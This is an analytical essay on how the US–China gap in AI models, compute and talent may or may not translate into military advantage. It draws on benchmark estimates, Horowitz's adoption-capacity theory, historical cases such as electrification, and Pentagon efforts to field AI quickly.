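# How a lead in AI affects military power and national security in the US–China rivalry

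## What AI leadership means and where the two countries stand

Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the main fields in which the United States and China compete, alongside trade, nuclear weapons and naval power in the western Pacific. Leaders in both countries believe that the one ahead in AI will have the stronger armed forces. Testing that claim requires defining "ahead", which can refer to the quality of a chatbot, the number of chips in a country's data centres or the software on a destroyer. Neither country leads in every area.

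Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, these can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training them and running them for users both take an enormous number of calculations. The processing power for this work is called compute, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

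A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Most leading American developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model, while most leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Anyone with enough hardware can run a published, or "open-weight", model on their own machines, which suits an army that wants to keep its work off other people's networks.

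An AI lead is how far one country is ahead of another in AI, usually measured in months between comparable models. If China's best model in December performs as well as America's best did in May, the American lead is seven months. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", but it did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November. In US government documents, the term therefore covers ordinary software as well as the systems far beyond human ability that "superintelligence" used to mean.

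### Who leads on what

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has used two different measures of AI leadership. He put the American lead in models at "six to nine months", in a remark that appears in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. He also said that the United States wins if 80 per cent of the world uses its technology, which is a measure of market share. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote the second remark and count five separate races, including those to build the best model and to bring AI into national security organisations. They give the United States a narrow edge in building the best model and call its position in the other races far more precarious.

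The United States is ahead of China in the quality of its best AI model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023.

The American lead in compute is wider. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the ratio between the top laboratories is about 16 to one, even counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that US sanctions raise the price of compute in China by about 60 per cent.

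The reason is that American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best chips, and US export controls restrict what China can buy. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips, so the American lead depends on factories about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast. China also designs chips, notably Huawei's Ascend line, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, judges that the volume of advanced chips and memory is what limits Chinese computing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruption in the semiconductor supply chain.

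China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. Qian discounts this advantage because industry uses almost two-thirds of the power and spare electricity does not help a laboratory that has no chips.

Which country leads in talent depends on whether one counts where researchers studied or where they work. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more of them now stay in China. But Qian reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025, and Chinese-origin researchers make up over a third of America's top AI researchers. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.

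The two countries are harder to compare on data. Laboratories in both start from much the same, mostly Western, internet data when they train models, and Chinese-language pages make up only about 1.1 per cent of the web. This weakens the popular belief that China's size and surveillance give it an advantage. Military data (radar tracks, drone video, the records of past operations) is a separate matter, and neither government publishes what it holds. The United States probably has more from real combat, since its forces have fought repeatedly over the past three decades while China last fought a major war in 1979. That is an inference from history, and it is weak evidence of which side has its records in a form that a model can use.

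The last item is use, where China's case is strongest in industry. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and its state programmes push AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. *Two Loops* (2026), written for the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a Chinese strategy in which widespread adoption and constant iteration matter more than a single breakthrough. The United States ranks only 24th in the world in AI adoption, at 28 per cent, according to Stanford University figures reported by The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. But the United States leads in commercial earnings, as China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. There is no ranking of military use like those for models, so the evidence has to come from purchases, exercises and wars.

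### How large the model gap is

One of the most quoted estimates of the US–China gap in AI comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, put V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* called that broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

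The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) then ran its own tests and put V4 about eight months behind. Its method comes from school examinations, with models as the students and test tasks as the exam questions. It assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between zero and one. When capability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI estimated capability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks), giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

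On the resulting scale, each 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 has a 50 per cent chance of solving. The American model with the score closest to V4's was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

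Converting scores into months requires another choice, because scores rise in jumps as new models come out. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 compares three methods. Matching a Chinese model to the next American model above it understates the gap, and matching it to the next one below overstates it. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' progress and measure the distance between them, which avoids both errors.

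Newer estimates are close to the earlier ones. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall and one from February on cyber tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute put the same model four months behind on hacking skills. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, its successor, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks by the autumn.

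| Source of estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in Willison | April 2026 | V4 with leading models, on DeepSeek's own choice of tests | 3–6 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 with US models, on public and non-public tests | about 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier US models | about 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models with closed models, on 70 cyber tasks | 4–5 |
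| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, on a cyber index | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | Best Chinese with best US model, on an index of many benchmarks | 7 (range 4–14) |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Best Chinese with earlier US models, across dozens of tests | 6.5 |

Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the US lead over China, based on general-purpose comparisons. Several commentators rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but CAISI ran its own tests and reached a similar estimate.

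### Why the tests may mislead

Other widely reported numbers make the gap look almost closed. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, as Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported in April. In October Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a record low of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure, reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), comes from comparing one DeepSeek score of 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on one public benchmark, LiveBench. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported a score of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on a different index, a shortfall of 28 per cent. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the choice of test, although new models had come out in between and the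 second index's method had recently changed.

In CAISI's tests, V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics contest, because the questions had become too easy to separate them. On a non-public test of translating programs from one computer language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 scored 44. Any average that includes many tests as easy as the mathematics contest will show near parity.

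Public questions can also end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and finds open-weight models four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten behind on the private ones. V4 likewise looked stronger on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, where it appeared level with American models only two months old. CAISI is part of the US government and has its own reasons to find a comfortable American lead, but it settled on its list of tests before seeing the results.

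None of these methods covers unreleased models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for them, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The July CAISI report gives some idea of what such models can add, because it included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. On a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. China also operates models that are not publicly available, according to Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec, who told The Cipher Brief that the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. The case for a longer American lead seems somewhat stronger, since it rests on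 known release habits, but nobody outside the two governments and their companies can check it.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released newer models.

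### What each government wants

In their latest Annual Threat Assessment, announced on 18 March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026), the US intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. They added that AI had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a structural shift in the document towards treating AI, quantum computing and advanced semiconductors as the primary components of national power.

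The 2030 date comes from China's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by then. Beijing's public programmes focus mostly on the economy. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan listed manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services among their targets. He noted separately that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack. China states its goal in terms of its own rise, so "displacing the United States" is an American reading of it, though achieving the goal may have that effect.

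US officials are blunter. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon (the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) based on the principle that speed wins. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks with China on AI safety were possible "because we are in the lead".

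China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can draw on a policy with no close American equivalent. Under military-civil fusion, the Chinese state tries to bring civilian technology, companies and researchers into the service of the military. Kahl and Mitre regard this as a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability. The Cipher Brief writes that China could put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow", but gives a more modest example, DeepSeek's part in modernising the PLA's healthcare system. Qian's general warning that foreign observers mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements applies here too. The fusion policy establishes that the state can call on its companies, but how much usable equipment results can be judged only from purchasing records and deployments.

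Most planners on both sides have in mind a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. The United States sells arms to Taiwan and has long left unclear whether it would fight for the island. In the 2025 threat assessment, the agencies described "steady but uneven" Chinese progress on capabilities that China could use to capture Taiwan, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understated China's Taiwan strategy in the following year's edition.

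Taiwan is a useful planning case for AI because the military problems are specific. An invasion fleet would have to cross a narrow strait under observation, American forces would have to operate from distant bases and ships, and each side would try to find the other's vessels first and disrupt its networks. The island's chip factories, the main source of American compute, would be at risk from the first day. Each side would also fight with whatever it had in service when the war began, so a seven-month lead between laboratories would matter little if the better model had not yet reached the ships and headquarters that needed it.

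## The argument that a lead in AI becomes a lead in security

The argument that a lead in AI brings security depends on several steps, and leaders tend to skip them. Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (quoted in Horowitz 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*). *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, calls the US–China contest "genuinely first-past-the-post".

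Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The country is ahead in AI.
2. It can turn that lead into military capability.
3. The lead lasts long enough to matter.
4. The rival cannot cheaply offset it.
5. The resulting military edge makes the country safer.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. This slightly understates the argument's strength, because a military that only half exploits a lead still gains something from it, but it explains how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

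### How each premise could fail

A lead in general-purpose models does not guarantee a lead in military AI. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces showed drones that could fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian report in *US, China race to build AI weapons* that Pentagon officials concluded the American programme for such aircraft lagged. The reporters found it unclear which country is furthest ahead overall, because many programmes are still in development and governments keep the budgets secret.

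Even a clear lead has no military use until armed forces have bought, tested and learned to work with the technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees AI playing a growing part in intelligence analysis and decision support, but expects the US military to find wider adoption harder, especially in autonomous physical systems. Kahl and Mitre blame slow procurement, a culture that resists change, and national security agencies' lack of early access to the newest models. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, also attributes the American gap to institutions rather than technology, and argues that scarcity has pushed adversaries towards deadlier choices than well-funded Western procurement allows.

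How long a lead has to last depends on what it is for. A lead of a few months could decide a short war that started in that time, but deterring an invasion of Taiwan for a decade would require the United States to keep renewing its lead. Imitation makes that difficult. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries can copy abilities without breaking into the Pentagon's systems, by training their own models on the outputs of the publicly released models underneath, a technique called distillation. Armies also copy methods. In *Fast Following*, the retired Australian general Ryan (2026) writes that battlefield lessons now spread within weeks and that Western militaries have been slow to get good at copying.

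The rival may also be able to blunt the lead without matching it. Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, argues that affordable drones and AI are narrowing the gap between Washington and its adversaries, and calls the conflict with Iran America's first experience of this. Iran's Shahed-136 drone is much cruder than an American cruise missile costing some $3 million, but it can fly a thousand kilometres or more. Horowitz explained to Schneider in *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that such drones, fired in large numbers, wear down air defences so that better weapons can get through. The rival may not need AI at all, since jamming, decoys or a bigger stock of missiles could each hurt a force that relies on superior software.

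The premise about safety is the hardest to test. A military edge can discourage attack, and a country that does not want to dominate anyone may still fear being the weaker side. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes that line and uses the same reasoning to argue that seeking superiority could provoke an attack. If superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, it argues, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might strike the data centres or chip factories before the work was complete. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also raises the possibility that China would attack if the United States pulled clearly ahead.

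Horowitz thinks such an attack is very unlikely, since China would be starting a war with a nuclear power based on a guess. Milder dangers remain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken. The research organisation RAND (2026) notes that AI's value to a country depends on how much benefit is left after accidents, misuse and disruption, which can do harm even without an enemy.

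### AI as an engine rather than a weapon

Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, focuses on how technology becomes military capability. In the 2018 article he argues that AI resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine more than any single weapon. Unlike a missile, which has one use, an engine can power a tank, a lorry or an aircraft, and its military value depends on what people build around it. AI can likewise steer a vehicle, pick out objects in drone video or help run a whole operation.

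In several of his historical cases, having the technology was not enough. By the middle of the nineteenth century every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussians were the first to combine them to project power quickly. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and at first valued carriers mainly for launching planes to spot the battleships' targets. It fell behind the American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a floating airfield.

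Horowitz explains such differences with a theory of adoption capacity, a military's financial and organisational ability to take up a new technology at scale. The financial demands depend on the cost of each unit and whether the technology has commercial uses, which help it spread. The organisational demands depend on how far the technology disrupts what a military sees as its main task, and whether it threatens the status of an elite such as an air force's fighter pilots. Rich states adopt first and keep their advantage when money is the obstacle, but when the obstacle is organisational, the strongest military may fail to adopt because it has the most invested in the old way of fighting.

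This implies that the same military will adopt some kinds of AI easily and resist others. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video automatically, fitted existing jobs and threatened no high-status group. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, was more disruptive. The US Navy passed over an armed aircraft based on it and chose the MQ-25, a drone that refuels piloted jets.

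Cost is less clearly a barrier for AI than for aircraft carriers. Training an advanced system takes expensive hardware, but the finished software is cheap to copy and needs far less computing to run than to train. Horowitz therefore set out two scenarios.

In one scenario, military AI stays close to commercial AI. The gains from moving first shrink because companies everywhere have a profit motive to imitate the leader, researchers publish their methods, and governments can draw on whatever their own firms have copied. Horowitz compares this world to the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, when several countries vied for the lead, rather than to the two-sided race to the moon. If everyone's systems are about equally good, armed forces will try to win by having more of them or using them more cleverly.

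In the other scenario, the uses that matter most in war have no civilian counterpart. No company needs software to coordinate a naval battle at machine speed, and few need a product that keeps working while an enemy jams and deceives it. A rival would have to steal such a system or figure out how it works from the outside. The first country to build one would therefore keep its advantage longer, and competition would stay among the leading powers. Very high computing costs would have the same effect by pricing out everyone else.

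The models of 2026 fit the commercial scenario better, since private companies build them and open-weight versions follow within months. But the military system around a model may not spread so easily. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and researcher, argues for the Modern War Institute that algorithms cross borders freely, while the skill of adapting them to a particular military problem is tacit and belongs to the organisation that learned it. Both of Horowitz's scenarios could therefore be true at once, if everyone can get the models but few can copy their military uses. Horowitz's article also covered only narrow AI, such as programs that play Go. His distinction between commercial and military uses is less clear for a model that can write code, read intelligence reports and draft plans.

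Horowitz expects a security dilemma whether military AI spreads slowly or quickly, so neither scenario gives much support to the premise that a lead brings security. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Each side fears that the other will develop capabilities it cannot match if military AI spreads slowly, and has to advance quickly just to keep up if it spreads fast. Governments are also likely to assume the worst because software is harder to observe than an aircraft carrier under construction.

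### Electrification and the industrial base

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) accept the comparison with electricity but reject the idea that commercial technologies make armed forces more equal. A military can buy electrical equipment without adopting electricity throughout its operations.

Economists call electricity, steam and computing general-purpose technologies. They keep improving, find uses almost everywhere and deliver their full benefits only after many other things have changed. Ding and Dafoe use the term "general-purpose military transformation" for what happens when one of these technologies remakes armed forces. Its effects are broad, since they come through many separate applications, and some are indirect, because a more productive economy can also make more weapons. The effects arrive late because skills and organisations take decades to adjust.

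Electricity fits this description well. It gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns, rather than the destructive rays that writers of the 1890s expected. Electric motors in factories made mass production possible, and American industry turned out more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War. These benefits took a long time to arrive. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried wireless by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have started integrating radio in 1899 but took 15 more years, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

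A country can be the first to apply a technology in war and still miss the wider military transformation, as Russia did. In 1904, during its war with Japan, the Russian military jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans could read its marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

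The Russian military had tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. But Russia had no leading electrical company and too few skilled workers. It also relied on foreign suppliers for key components, and the war cut off those supplies. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

Russia was also poorer and less well organised than Britain, and either weakness could explain the failure. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare electricity with the submarine, a technology of the same period with few uses outside war. Russia nearly kept pace in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and the first submarine minelayer, launched in 1912. If poverty or poor organisation fully explained the failure, the submarines should have lagged as badly as the telephones. The comparison is useful but imperfect,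 because the submarines depended on German engines and suffered from the same electrical weakness. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge the limits of a single case and caution that AI differs from electricity, notably in its autonomy.

In the present rivalry, their theory favours the country whose military can draw on a wide base of AI engineers and infrastructure, rather than the one with the most brilliant researchers. This may well favour the United States, but China, unlike Russia in 1914, has abundant engineers, factories and electricity. Much then depends on how well China's military connects with that base. Ding and Dafoe cite a 2013 study that found weak links between China's military and civilian information-technology sectors, while Dotterrer, like Kahl and Mitre, sees the connection as a Chinese strength.

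The theory also implies that AI will change military power slowly. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly describes the competition as a marathon of diffusion rather than a sprint.

### AI that speeds up its own adoption

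Unlike electricity, a sufficiently capable AI system might do the work needed to put it to use, such as refitting workplaces and training staff. This is the best reason to doubt that AI will follow the historical pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument that such systems could adapt to the organisation that uses them, learn on the job and remove obstacles to their own deployment. Each task they automate would make the next one easier to automate, and competition between states would add pressure to allow this automation.

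AI could also speed up AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers systems that make themselves much more capable by improving software on existing chips. Early leads in ordinary technologies tend to erode as rivals invest and imitate, but RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a competing view in which general AI lets the leader entrench its position permanently. On that view, the country with the best model also has the best tool for fielding it and for staying ahead.

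The reply is strongest for work done on computers, such as cyber operations, intelligence analysis and planning, and weaker where shipyards, test ranges or legislatures cause the delay. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cautions that human and institutional responses may not speed up as AI does. Horowitz told Schneider that, during his time at the Pentagon, officials had to give Congress more than 40 briefings to move about 0.05 per cent of the defence budget into Replicator, a programme to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems. A better model could have written the briefings faster, but members of Congress would still have had to agree.

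Sarma and colleagues say the evidence on how quickly AI is adopted is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding an organisation around it. Ding and Dafoe's article was accepted in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, so their timetable predates most of what people now know about these systems. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive result would require an extremely fast jump in capability, because other states could keep up with a gradual one.

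### Counting the lead in the field

FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that China's military AI is better understood as an adoption contest than a technology contest. Horowitz has a similar worry. American companies may make the breakthroughs while the US government is slow to use them, and China may get there later but adopt faster. A simple formula makes the worry precise:

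**Fielded lead = model gap + rival's fielding delay − own fielding delay**

The model gap is the AI lead measured in months. A fielding delay is the time from a model's release until military units use it regularly. The fielded lead is what remains of the model gap after accounting for both countries' fielding delays.

Suppose the gap is 7 months, and American units take 24 months to put a new model into regular use while Chinese units take 18. In December 2026, American units would be using a model from December 2024. Chinese units would be using one from June 2025, but with the 7-month gap it would only match an American model from November 2024, so the American lead in models in military use would be one month.

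| Model gap | Rival's delay | Own delay | Fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 months | 24 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 18 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 7 months | 12 months | 24 months | −5 months |

In the last row, the country with the better laboratories is five months behind in military use of AI. The seven-month gap is close to current estimates, but the delays are illustrative, not measurements of either military.

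By this arithmetic, cutting a month from the leader's own delay is worth as much as adding a month to the lead between laboratories. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, likewise argued in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that a three-month gap can vanish quickly if the other side is better at putting models to work. The Pentagon appears to agree. Its AI strategy, as Dotterrer quotes it, treats "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables" and directs the department to integrate commercial models within 30 days of public release.

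The formula gives each military a single delay, although an office assistant will probably reach its users long before new software reaches a warship's weapons. It leaves out scale, so a model in regular use at one headquarters counts the same as a model in use at a thousand. It also leaves out where a model can run. Ships and forward bases may lose their connection to distant data centres, and they could not then use a model that depends on that connection.

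A lead measured in months also doesn't translate directly into fighting power. Horowitz told Schneider that it is not yet clear whether the security benefits of AI rise in step with how advanced it is. A 13-month lead may be worth nothing for a task that any competent model can do, while a one-month lead could matter a lot if it brought a new ability to break into networks. The value of a month also depends on the pace of research. If AI development doubled in speed, a force five months behind would be missing what used to be ten months of progress.

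The formula also omits skill in using the technology. When Germany attacked France in 1940, both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Horowitz attributes Germany's large advantage to blitzkrieg, a new way of using them together. Measuring how many months one side's equipment was ahead of the other's would not have revealed this advantage.

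## How quickly each military puts new models to use

Before a military can field a newly released model, it has to approve it for secure networks, buy it, connect it to military data, test it, train people to use it and change how units work. Orders from senior leaders can shorten the first two steps fairly easily. The later steps need work by thousands of people in units, schools and test ranges, and seem to take most of the time.

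### From release to routine use

Hegseth tried to speed up the whole process with his AI strategy of 9 January 2026. It put the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of meeting the 30-day target for new models and made deployment at that speed a primary criterion for choosing suppliers (Department of War, 2026).

Software first needs a security approval, called an "authorisation to operate", before it can run on a military network. Offices have not always accepted each other's approvals, and Hegseth told them to do so quickly. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. The Pentagon has moved fast at this step. On 1 May 2026 it went from having one frontier AI company on its most highly classified networks to having eight, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and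 Chaudhry, 2026).

Military purchasing has resisted reform for decades. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes an Army history of attempts to fix it between 1960 and 2009, in which study after study reached the same findings and led to only minor improvements. The Pentagon has now abolished its formal process for deciding what equipment it needs. That process was slow, but companies could see from it what to build. The board that replaced it also has no power over Congress, which controls the money. When Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, asked a House subcommittee for funds, its members wanted a line-by-line account, which left a new office little room to experiment.

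After the Pentagon buys a model, someone has to connect it to military data. In 2024 an Army project manager said the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy official said the fleet captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. Hegseth gave every part of the Pentagon 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data, and seven days to justify any refusal to share. The catalogues had been compulsory since May 2021, so he was partly admitting that nearly five years of instructions had not been enough.

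Testing a new system can take longer than all the work before it. The Navy awarded the contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. The Pentagon did not clear it for operations until 2019, and the Navy decided to give it up in 2024. A language model needs no flight trials, but it can do so many things that testers struggle to decide what to test.

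Training and doctrine (the official guidance on how units fight) come last, and a model can fail at this stage after passing every earlier one. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard about the episode from a defence official, attributes it to a lack of doctrine and training. Even simple changes to military routine are slow. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the current version in June 2025.

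GenAI.mil shows how quickly a military can adopt new models when it can skip most of these steps. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025 to offer commercial AI models to its three million military and civilian personnel. Someone drafting a memo or summarising a regulation needs no new doctrine and little connection to operational data, so replacing the model every month is a realistic goal. The platform is meant to serve all three million people, but that figure doesn't show how many use it or for what.

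Existing systems can also take in new models quickly. The Pentagon has been developing the Maven targeting software since 2017 and recently added frontier models to it. By then, Maven already had data feeds, trained users and a place in the chain of command. A headquarters may therefore need years to establish its first AI system but only weeks to upgrade it later.

### Missed deadlines and new orders

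Hegseth also picked seven "pace-setting projects" to show what the new approach could do. Besides GenAI.mil, they include AI agents for managing battles, faster combat simulation, a contest to find new tactics for AI-enabled weapons and a scheme to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months, until 9 July, to give a first demonstration with its intended users. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status by mid-August. Other programmes are unlikely to move faster, because these projects had senior sponsors, monthly reviews and priority for resources. However, a delay of some weeks would be normal in defence programmes, and some of the work may be secret.

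President Trump issued a second set of orders on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The stated aim was to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff. The memorandum set the same deadline for the agencies to start sharing data and models with one another and to introduce an AI training curriculum.

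The memorandum also gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems and checking that they still work once in service. Other officials had 90 days to plan secure computing facilities and an AI testing range, if Congress pays for them. Trump wanted assurance that no supplier could disable a system that troops depend on.

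Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 names no office responsible for making sure AI is reliable and directs no money to the work. The first objection is a little too strong, since the memorandum does say who must write the test methods. The second is fair, and writing a method costs little compared with the rest of testing. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. His co-author, Horowitz, sees more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum it replaced, and his main doubt is whether the administration will carry out what it has written.

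### Eight barriers and one long failure

Steckler, a researcher at GovAI and a former Army aviation officer, sorts the causes of delay into eight barriers: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial limits, testing requirements, the difficulty of integrating new systems into units, and human oversight. Human oversight still causes delays after a system is in service. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, because the rules had become stricter.

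Several of these barriers combined to hinder the Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones. In Iraq in 2006, a unit called Task Force ODIN teamed unmanned aircraft with Apache attack helicopters. Its commander said this raised the mission success rate from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The task force kept changing its equipment and methods, and treated drones as combat power in their own right.

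The Army took up the idea again in 2014 to fill the gap left by a scout helicopter it was retiring. It chose the RQ-7 Shadow, a drone that infantry brigades had used for surveillance, to assist Apache pilots. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Operating it from the cockpit added work for crews who already had too much to do, and some units deployed without their Shadows.

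The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Officers earned promotion by persisting and reporting success, and junior leaders had few ways to report that the pairing did not work. Steckler's own squadron was named the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. This is one participant's account of a single programme, and the Shadow was an ageing drone rather than a new AI model, but the case fits Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity. A rule about fielding speed would not have helped, because the Army had already fielded the drone and then used it badly for ten years.

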